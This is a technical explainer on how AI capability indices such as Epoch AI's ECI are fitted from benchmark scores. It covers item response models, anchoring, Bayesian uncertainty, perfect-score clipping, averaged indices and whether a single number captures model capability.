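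If test C is placed on the scale using bridge models from test B, errors in B's placement carry over to C, and linking C adds more. A scale that covers several generations of benchmarks therefore needs many bridge models for each pair of linked benchmarks, preferably models that score in the middle of the range on both.

### Shift and stretch

Even scores measured without error would not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty (the shift) leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty (the stretch) also leaves the predictions the same, because α(C − D) does not change. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in where they put zero and in the size of a degree.

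Ho and colleagues remove both freedoms by setting the difficulty of a reference benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, as in the example with test A. Their reference is WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model with a capability of 1 should score 73%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83%, 86% and 93%.

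The numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the researchers suggest comparing them with a familiar gap, the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between those two models.

Other versions of the model remove the two freedoms differently. Epoch AI now makes the difficulties of all benchmarks add up to 0 and their slopes multiply to 1, before converting the results to the ECI scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits a similar model to measure how fast AI prices are falling, with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the reference benchmark. In principle, none of these choices affects the ranking of models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

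A single reference benchmark is enough only if bridge models (those tested on more than one benchmark) connect all the others to it. If one set of models had scores only on old benchmarks and another set only on new ones, each group would have its own zero and unit, and no calculation could relate the two scales.

After fixing the scale's shift and stretch, we still have to choose the curve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that any increasing transformation of the capability scale gives an equally valid model, as long as the curve changes to match. For example, if we replace every capability C with X = e^C and every difficulty D with Y = e^D, the expected score becomes X^α/(X^α + Y^α). This gives the same predictions as before, so benchmark scores alone cannot show which scale is right. But equal steps on the old scale become equal ratios, so a capability that grows linearly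 on the old scale grows exponentially on the new one.

### The scores behind the fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's public database, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The main analysis uses only data from 2023 or later, because earlier results are sparse. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. The rest of the scores came from outside sources, whose set-ups can differ between models. When a model had several results on the same benchmark under different settings, the researchers used the highest.

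They also tried to avoid systems tuned for one benchmark, such as the many software packages built around models to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified. These systems are rarely tested on other benchmarks, so their scores do little to link one benchmark to another. Their scores could also overstate their general capability.

A table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks has room for 6,802 scores. About 19% of it is filled, an average of seven scores per model. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Larger collections tend to have more gaps. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* (2026), a rebuild of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, has only 6% of its table filled. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks have no results from models released after about mid-2024. The latest models are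 therefore linked to these tests only indirectly, through older models and other benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark scores. A model with only one score doesn't help link the benchmarks, because the fit can always choose a capability that reproduces that score exactly. Each additional score helps position the benchmarks relative to one another. In the full data, we can think of 179 of the 1,324 scores as setting the capabilities of the 179 models. The other 1,145 determine 74 benchmark parameters, which are the 38 difficulties and 38 slopes minus the two that the researchers fixed for WinoGrande. That many scores is plenty on average, but some benchmarks have far fewer than others.

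### Finding the best fit

The researchers start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so the equation predicts 50% for every model on every benchmark. A standard least-squares program then adjusts all 253 unknowns together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The fitting usually takes a few seconds.

The program also adds a penalty for large parameter values, a technique called regularisation. This keeps poorly measured values from becoming extreme. For example, if a model scored 100% on every test it took, a higher capability estimate would always fit slightly better, so without the penalty there would be no best estimate.

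Scores near the ceiling have little influence because the program measures errors in percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, raising a model's capability by 0.1 increases its expected score by 10 percentage points from a starting score of 50%, but by less than 1 point from 98%. If the model also has mid-range scores on other benchmarks, those scores largely determine its estimated capability, and a lucky answer near the ceiling has little effect on the estimate. The large errors in the example above arise when near-ceiling scores are the only link.

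Zhu measures errors in logits instead. Predicting 98% for a score of 99% then counts as much as predicting 50% for a score of 67%, so scores near the ceiling have much more influence. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so Zhu changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The adjustment is arbitrary, but halving it hardly changed the study's estimate of how fast prices fell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also works in logits, but it estimates a separate noise level for each test. Saturated tests also get less weight in its estimates of the strongest systems' capability.

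### Single questions or whole benchmarks

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Rasch's formula, σ(θ − b), is called the one-parameter version because each question has only one parameter, its difficulty b. Lord and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the two-parameter version, σ(a(θ − b)), which adds a slope a for each question.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to fit these formulas. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then look for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the whole table most probable, by maximising the sum of ln p over the right answers and ln(1 − p) over the wrong ones, where p is the predicted probability of a right answer.

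Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks because they wanted to cover as many subjects and levels of difficulty as possible, and many benchmarks publish only average scores. But an average does not show which questions a model can answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose score of 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition does not help predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. Two models with the same average may also succeed on different questions. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, cite a study which found that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the items.

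An average score also doesn't show how many questions it is based on. A score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 41 problems, but only 0.4 points on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. The least-squares fit treats both scores as equally reliable. If the fit used answers to individual questions, the larger test would automatically count for more. Researchers could also find suspicious questions, such as those that strong models get wrong more often than weak models do.

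Question-level data can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed to test a new model. After estimating the difficulty of 37,682 questions, Truong and colleagues needed only 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark to estimate how a new model's performance scaled with compute. Past average scores cannot be used to choose those questions.

### The benchmark-splitting problem

Using averages also makes the results depend on how people divide questions into benchmarks. Suppose someone randomly splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately. A model that does unusually well on the original will probably do unusually well on both halves, so the fit counts the same unusual result twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially doubles the benchmark's weight, even though the questions and answers haven't changed.

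The 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's current index include four FrontierMath entries, which are the old and revised versions of the first three tiers and of Tier 4. Tier 4 is enough harder than the first three tiers to justify a separate entry. But the old and revised versions share most of their problems, so when a model has scores on both, the index counts many of the same problems twice.

Fitting individual questions removes this problem, because it doesn't matter which benchmark a question belongs to, but large benchmarks can then dominate. With one entry per question, MMLU would have about 47 times the weight of FrontierMath, which has 338 problems. Krsteski and colleagues collected results on 11,891 individual tasks from 30 benchmarks of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Two tests of whether models call software functions correctly supply 18% of these tasks, while Cybench,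 a cybersecurity test, supplies only 15 tasks. Whether the fit uses benchmark scores or individual questions, someone has to decide how much each subject should count.

Krsteski and colleagues fitted Rasch's one-parameter model to their data and compared the resulting ranking with Epoch AI's. For the 74 models that appear in both, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. That is fairly close, given that the two rankings use different benchmarks and methods. Adding a slope for each task changed the ranking little, with a correlation of 0.99 between the one- and two-parameter versions. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the distances between them, which a chart of progress depends on.

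Results from question-level data still depend on the sample. Zhou and colleagues note that the parameters from item response theory depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks researchers include.

### How well the model fits

A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explains slightly more of the variance in the scores than the logistic curve. The logistic curve does slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, at −6,490 compared with −6,472, where lower is better. Both versions have 253 parameters, so the two results probably differ because they are based on different data. The share of variance seems to be calculated from scores that the researchers held back from the fit, and the criterion from the scores used in it. If so, the typical error of the logistic version is about 10 percentage points on held-back scores and 7 points on the scores it was fitted to.

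The two curves fit about equally well but give different distances. In the example with three models, the logistic function puts model 2 exactly halfway between models 1 and 3. A straight line makes the distance from model 1 to model 2 proportional to the 38 percentage points between their scores on A, and the distance from model 2 to model 3 proportional to the 46 points between their scores on B, so the second distance is 21% longer. Over dozens of benchmarks such differences may partly cancel out, but a good fit does not prove that the units are equal.

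The equation fits some benchmarks much better than others. It explains an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It fits GeoBench, where models identify places from images, poorly. It also has no parameters for the score a model would get by guessing or for a ceiling below 100%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version starts each benchmark's curve at the guessing score, and the lab suggests adding ceilings too, because without them saturation can look like extreme difficulty.

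The researchers also tested choices they had made before fitting. When they lowered the number of benchmarks that a model needs for inclusion, most capabilities stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low values. Replacing WinoGrande with other reference benchmarks changed the results very little. A pure least-squares fit would give the same relative distances with any reference benchmark, so the small changes probably come from the penalty on large values, which depends on where zero is. Leaving out random groups of benchmarks also had little effect on the estimated rate of progress.

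Zhu's study gives a reason to be more cautious about distances. Zhu first fits ten benchmarks that have enough results from both before and after July 2024, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing the other 54. This stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any faults in the ten linking benchmarks affect everything else. Six of the ten showed signs that their questions may have leaked into training data. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998.

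However, the distances changed enough to affect Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of a given level of capability is falling. If the capability estimates are treated as exact, the price fell by about 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and about 32% without the six suspect ones. The method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for uncertainty in the capability estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, and the data were too noisy to rule out no change.

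### Tests that no model does well on

The least reliable estimates are the difficulties of the newest and hardest benchmarks, which, as mentioned earlier, are probably too high. If the best model scores 2% on a new test, the logit of its score is −3.9. A slope of 4 would then put the test's difficulty about 1.0 unit above the model's capability, while a slope of 2 would put it 1.9 units above. We cannot tell which slope is right, because estimating it requires models with clearly different scores, and all the scores on such a test are close to zero.

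When a model scores near zero on a test, the least-squares fit does little to narrow down how far the test's difficulty exceeds the model's capability. With a slope of 4, the expected score is 1.8% if the gap is one unit and 0.03% if it is two. This difference of less than two percentage points is small compared with the typical errors in the data.

These uncertain difficulties have less effect on the capability estimates. If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, moderate changes in their capabilities barely alter the predicted scores, so the benchmark has little influence on their capability estimates. Its difficulty can be estimated more precisely once some models reach the steep part of the curve. Because the fit estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, those new scores can also slightly change the estimates for older models that never took the test, as Epoch AI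 warns users of the index.

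## How the fitted model becomes a published index

The fit places every model on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. To publish an index, Epoch AI also has to decide which scores to use, how to clean them and what numbers to report. These choices affect the result, and Epoch AI has revised several of them since the index began. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for the calculation. It also says that Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues and employs some of them, but that Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

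### Two anchors

Epoch AI rescales the fitted capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. For any other model m,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

Ho and colleagues put these two models at 1.81 and 2.65, so 20 ECI points correspond to 0.84 of their units, and one unit is about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on their scale, converts to 125. Benchmark difficulties convert in the same way. Slopes are divided by about 24, so a slope of 4 becomes about 0.17 per ECI point.

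Epoch AI chose the values 130 and 150 only to get a convenient range and may change them later. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that a ten-point rise always adds the same number of logits to a model's expected score on a given benchmark.

Because the anchors define the unit, an error in the distance between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's raw capability, widening the distance between the anchors by 5%, while every other model's raw capability stays the same. GPT-5 remains at 150 by definition and a model close to 130 hardly moves, but Claude Fable 5.2 drops by about two points even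 though its own benchmark scores have not changed.

### Choosing and cleaning the scores

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also includes older tests, because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise. Every benchmark must give a score between 0 and 1, which rules out benchmarks that report chess-style Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena.

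Of the 59 benchmarks Epoch AI lists, it runs 13 itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from AI developers' reports. Developers may publish only favorable results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include results whether they are good or bad. Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are older tests, such as GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande, so selective reporting probably distorts estimates for older models more than those for the newest.

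Models that developers have tuned for particular benchmarks are a harder problem, because their scores are high even when someone else runs the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that such tuning is more common among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If so, the index understates how far these models are behind the best proprietary ones.

Unlike Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI now corrects for guessing and faulty questions before the fit. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest attainable score counts as 100%. For example, it found an error rate of 40% in the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on that version would count as about 63%. This correction assumes that models never earn points on faulty problems, and it is too large if they sometimes do. When a model has scores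 on both the old and the revised FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the revised score in the fit so that shared problems do not count twice.

Like Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI uses only a model's highest result on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the most each model can do, but it slightly favours models tested in many settings, since one of several noisy results is likely to be high by chance.

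Epoch AI originally gave a score to any model with four benchmark results, before it began to require four between 10% and 90%. A strong new model can miss this target on old benchmarks by doing too well, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder ones. (Separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity have their own rules.)

### Why old models' scores move

New data can change older models' index scores because a single fit produces all the estimates. For example, if several new models do better on a benchmark than their other results predict, the fit may lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, so an older model's score on it would imply less capability than before.

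These shifts can amount to two or three points. In an early Epoch AI table, based on 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 scored about 141 and o3 scored 144. In a later Epoch AI table, they scored 143 and 147. Some of the increase may have occurred because the early table listed each level of reasoning effort separately. GPT-6 Astra's score also rose, from 166 when Epoch AI first reported it to 169 in November 2026. It is therefore safest to compare models using values that Epoch AI published at the same time.

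The early table also shows that gaps of less than a point mean little. GPT-5 scored 149.6 at high reasoning effort and 150 at medium effort, although it scored higher at high effort on both the mock competition exam (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%).

### From an ECI value back to benchmark scores

An ECI value is easier to understand as a set of expected benchmark scores. To calculate an expected score, we put the ECI value into the logistic formula with the benchmark's difficulty and slope. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model at 150 has an expected logit of 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) ≈ 0.97, which corresponds to a score of 72%. The table gives expected scores at other ECI values, both for ARC-AGI and for WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a shallower slope.

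| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for weak models and easier for strong ones. The five-point index gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 corresponds to only half a percentage point on ARC-AGI, which is nearly saturated at that level, but about four percentage points on WeirdML.

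Epoch AI publishes similar curves for three mathematics benchmarks that together cover most of the scale. In its early table, models reached about 50% on GSM8K at an ECI of around 110 and on the mock competition exam at around 137. No model in the table reached 50% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

Individual models can be far from the curve. Seven models in that table had an ECI within half a point of 130, and their scores on the mock exam ranged from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for GPT-4.1 nano. An ECI value therefore predicts the average score of several models with similar ECIs better than it predicts the score of any one of them.

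### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian fit uses the same equation for the expected score, but it works out how plausible each possible set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes is, whereas least squares finds a single best set. It combines a prior, which describes what values are plausible before we see any scores, with a likelihood, which describes how probable the observed scores would be for given values.

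Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors from −50 to 50 on the scale used for fitting, where a typical slope is 1. This range is so wide that the estimates depend almost entirely on the scores. For the slopes, Epoch AI uses a hierarchical prior, assuming that they vary around a typical value and estimating the amount of variation from the data. The starting guess is that about two-thirds of the slopes lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one.

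If a benchmark has many mid-range scores, the data can easily override this guess. But when every model scores close to zero on a new test, the estimated slope stays near the typical one, and uncertainty about the slope widens the range of plausible difficulties for that test.

The likelihood uses the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Each benchmark b has its own noise level, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of scores around the curve when the expected score is 50%. For any expected score μ, the standard deviation is

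2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

Epoch AI's prior for σ_b is centred on 0.1. At that value, a score's standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points when it is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%. Chance alone would produce errors of this size on a test with 25 questions. Most benchmarks have many more questions, so this much noise would come mainly from differences between models' strengths and between test set-ups.

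Because the assumed noise shrinks towards the ceiling, high scores have more influence than they did under least squares. In a simplified calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* assumes that a benchmark's noise is constant and divides it by the steepness of the curve to find the uncertainty in a model's ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times larger at 95% because the curve is about five times flatter there. With Epoch AI's noise formula, it would be only 2.3 times larger.

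### Intervals and direct comparisons

No simple formula gives the result of this fit, so Epoch AI draws random samples from it. A standard run produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Sets that agree better with the scores and priors appear more often.

Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately. A model's published score is its average over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the assumptions of the fit are right, the model's true value lies in that interval with 90% probability.

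Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because the conversion fixes them at exactly 130 and 150 in every draw. The gap between their capabilities is still uncertain, but the conversion moves that uncertainty into the intervals of all the other models. The effect is largest for models far from these two anchors, including the newest ones.

This makes it misleading to compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. Suppose four draws give these values for two imaginary models:

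| Draw | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 162 |
| 2 | 167 | 168 |
| 3 | 170 | 167 |
| 4 | 173 | 171 |

The two models' ranges overlap almost completely, but X is ahead in three of the four draws. Their values rise and fall together across draws because the models share the same anchors and many of the same benchmarks. Counting the draws in which X is ahead accounts for this correlation and gives X a 75% probability of being more capable.

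Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the estimated gap is about 0.6 times its standard deviation in the first comparison and 2.3 times in the second.

These probabilities are probably too close to 0 or 1. The formula treats a model's deviations from its predicted scores as independent across benchmarks, but a model that is unusually good at mathematics will tend to beat its predicted score on every mathematics benchmark. The fit counts each of these results as separate evidence of general capability, which makes the intervals too narrow. The probabilities also don't account for the choice of benchmarks, and a different selection might favour the other model.

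The revision changed the scores very little. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about one point on average, which is small compared with the 20 points between the anchors but could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

### The trouble with perfect scores

The beta distribution in Epoch AI's revised model cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9% before the fit. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the 99.9% limit is arbitrary and that the results depend on it.

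The cause is that the logit of 100% is infinite. Least squares gives nearly the same fit whether we record a perfect score as 99.9% or 99.99%, because the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the logarithm of the beta likelihood contains the term ln(1 − score), which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9%, −9.2 for 99.99% and minus infinity for 100%. The beta fit therefore responds to the logit of the score, which keeps growing as the clipping limit approaches 100%.

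The table shows the effect of one perfect score on a benchmark with the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI. The calculation uses an assumed noise level of 0.1 and leaves out the model's other scores.

| Perfect score recorded as | Logit | Best-fitting expected score | Implied ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 97.4% | 163 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 98.8% | 167 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.3% | 169 |

Each extra 9 adds between two and four ECI points. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, it would add about 2.6 times as many. In practice, the effect on a model's published score is smaller, because every model in the index also has some mid-range scores. But the clipped scores also affect the benchmark's estimated slope and noise level, which can change other models' scores.

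The problem may grow as better models get perfect scores on more of the older benchmarks. One solution would be to model the number of correct answers instead of the percentage. Getting 41 out of 41 questions right has a nonzero probability for a model of any capability, so scores wouldn't need to be clipped. A perfect score on 41 questions would also count as weaker evidence than a perfect score on 1,000.

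### An index that averages scores

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index: a weighted average of results from tests that the firm runs itself, with no estimates of difficulty or slope. Artificial Analysis says the current version combines nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the index, but the benchmarks within it can have different weights. In coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%.

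Such an index is easy to check by hand. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. These average 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

One of the nine benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%. It uses each model's rating from when the model joined the index, so that later comparisons with new models do not change old totals.

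A model's total is therefore more stable than its ECI, as long as the firm keeps the same benchmarks. But an average saturates along with its components, so the firm has to replace saturated benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. In October it removed three more benchmarks, added two and upgraded three others.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. A chart that joined these results would show the best models getting slightly worse, although Epoch AI's comparison indicates that GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of June's leader. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model also grew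 from 3 points to 12 with the October version, and its harder tests may account for some of the increase.

The order of the top two models is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while the ECI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being the more capable model. A modest change in the weights or the choice of benchmarks could reverse either result because the leads are so small.

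### Linking the versions

Following progress over several years with the Intelligence Index requires linking its versions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a paper first released in January 2026, does this to study how quickly AI models lose their commercial value. It counts three named versions since 2024 and at least five more occasions when the firm rescaled the index without changing its name. The median ratio of a model's score after such a change to its score before was between 0.56 and 0.88, so a typical model with a score of 50 would have dropped to between 28 and 44.

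A simple way to link versions is chain-linking, which economists use for price indices. If the models that appear in both versions score 20% lower in the new one, we divide all the new scores by 0.8. This assumes that the change multiplied every model's score by the same factor, which is unlikely if the new benchmarks test different skills.

For its main results, the paper fits its own IRT model, similar to Epoch AI's, to scores on individual benchmarks. The researchers treat a revised benchmark as a new test if the revision changed the scores of more than half the models and the median change was at least one percentage point. The fit uses 40 tests and gives a capability estimate for each of 733 model versions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o is set to zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of capability among models with a listed price.

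This model also has to clip perfect scores before taking logits. It lowers them to 99.5%, which gives a logit of 5.3, compared with 6.9 for Epoch AI's limit of 99.9%.

The IRT scale ranks AI models in mostly the same order as the index it replaces, with a rank correlation of 0.91 or higher within each version of the Intelligence Index. Chain-linking gives nearly the same order as the IRT model over the whole period, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

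A comparison with the ECI tests the distances between models, not only their order. The researchers estimated how fast competitors' progress reduces a model's share of revenue, which depends on how much more capable the new models are. For models that appear on both scales, the estimate was only about 3% higher with the ECI than with the researchers' own scale. The two scales share some benchmarks, such as MMLU, so they are not fully independent, but they differ in their other benchmarks, who ran the tests and how they model noise.

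## Whether one number can describe a model's capability

The ECI gives each model a single number, so its equation predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark. If model X has a higher capability than model Y, it should beat Y at mathematics, coding and identifying places from photographs. The gap between their scores can vary by benchmark, but any reversal of the order counts as noise. Specialists in mental testing call a set of tests unidimensional if it fits this pattern.

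Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what AI models can do. They used one because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work. It mostly did, explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of the exceptions look more like real differences in skill than noise.

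### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Benchmarks are likely to agree less when someone is choosing between models released in the same month.

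The ECI has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in this comparison, which is unsurprising because their scores go into the index. But the lowest correlation is only 0.46, so a model's ECI is a poor guide to its rank on at least one benchmark.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is another way to count dimensions. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and plenty of data, each component would capture about 8% of the variation. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%. A large first component therefore mostly means that the benchmarks correlate strongly.

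In an influential early study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the test scores of 77 language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The tests covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores and was roughly an average of all the tests. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

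Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The smaller components were useful too. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would work as agents, programming ability mattered most.

Later studies also found a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest factor accounted for almost 70%, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

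*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether the smaller factors matter, using July 2026 data from Artificial Analysis on 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The first component captured 79% of the variation, and no other component was larger than random data would produce. Four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, including GDPval, did not form a separate factor.

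Zhu then predicted each of those four benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in held-out results, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with linear prediction methods. It reversed with methods based on decision trees, but those were less accurate overall. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. A single number therefore loses a little information, and not only about professional work.

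The loss may matter more at the top of a ranking. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a statistical model with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. For pairs of one right and one wrong answer held out from the fit, it gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a statistical model with a single dimension.

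Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A very high average may partly reflect unusual strength on particular tests, or luck.

### Size and age

A general factor could appear because larger models do better on nearly everything, which makes scores on unrelated skills rise together. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, removing the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

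Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date. This adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the variation the benchmarks share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar fall with 19 models and five benchmarks. Subtracting the time trend lowered the first component's share of all variation from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

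Some models seem to be generally better than others of the same age. The effect of size and age is not in itself a problem for a chart of progress, because developers improve models partly by making them larger. But because of that effect, a high correlation over several years is weak evidence that one number can distinguish between this year's leading models.

### "Claudiness"

A residual is the gap between a model's actual score and the score the fit predicts. If capability had only one dimension, the residuals would be random. Ho and colleagues found that some of them depended on the developer. Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 beat their predicted scores on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its prediction. On the image benchmark GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this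 weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on coding and Google DeepMind on images.

Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025. The first principal component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark with a large weight a positive one. A second component was just about large enough to be distinguishable from noise. These were some of its largest weights:

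| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Judging physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A high value means a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general capability. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

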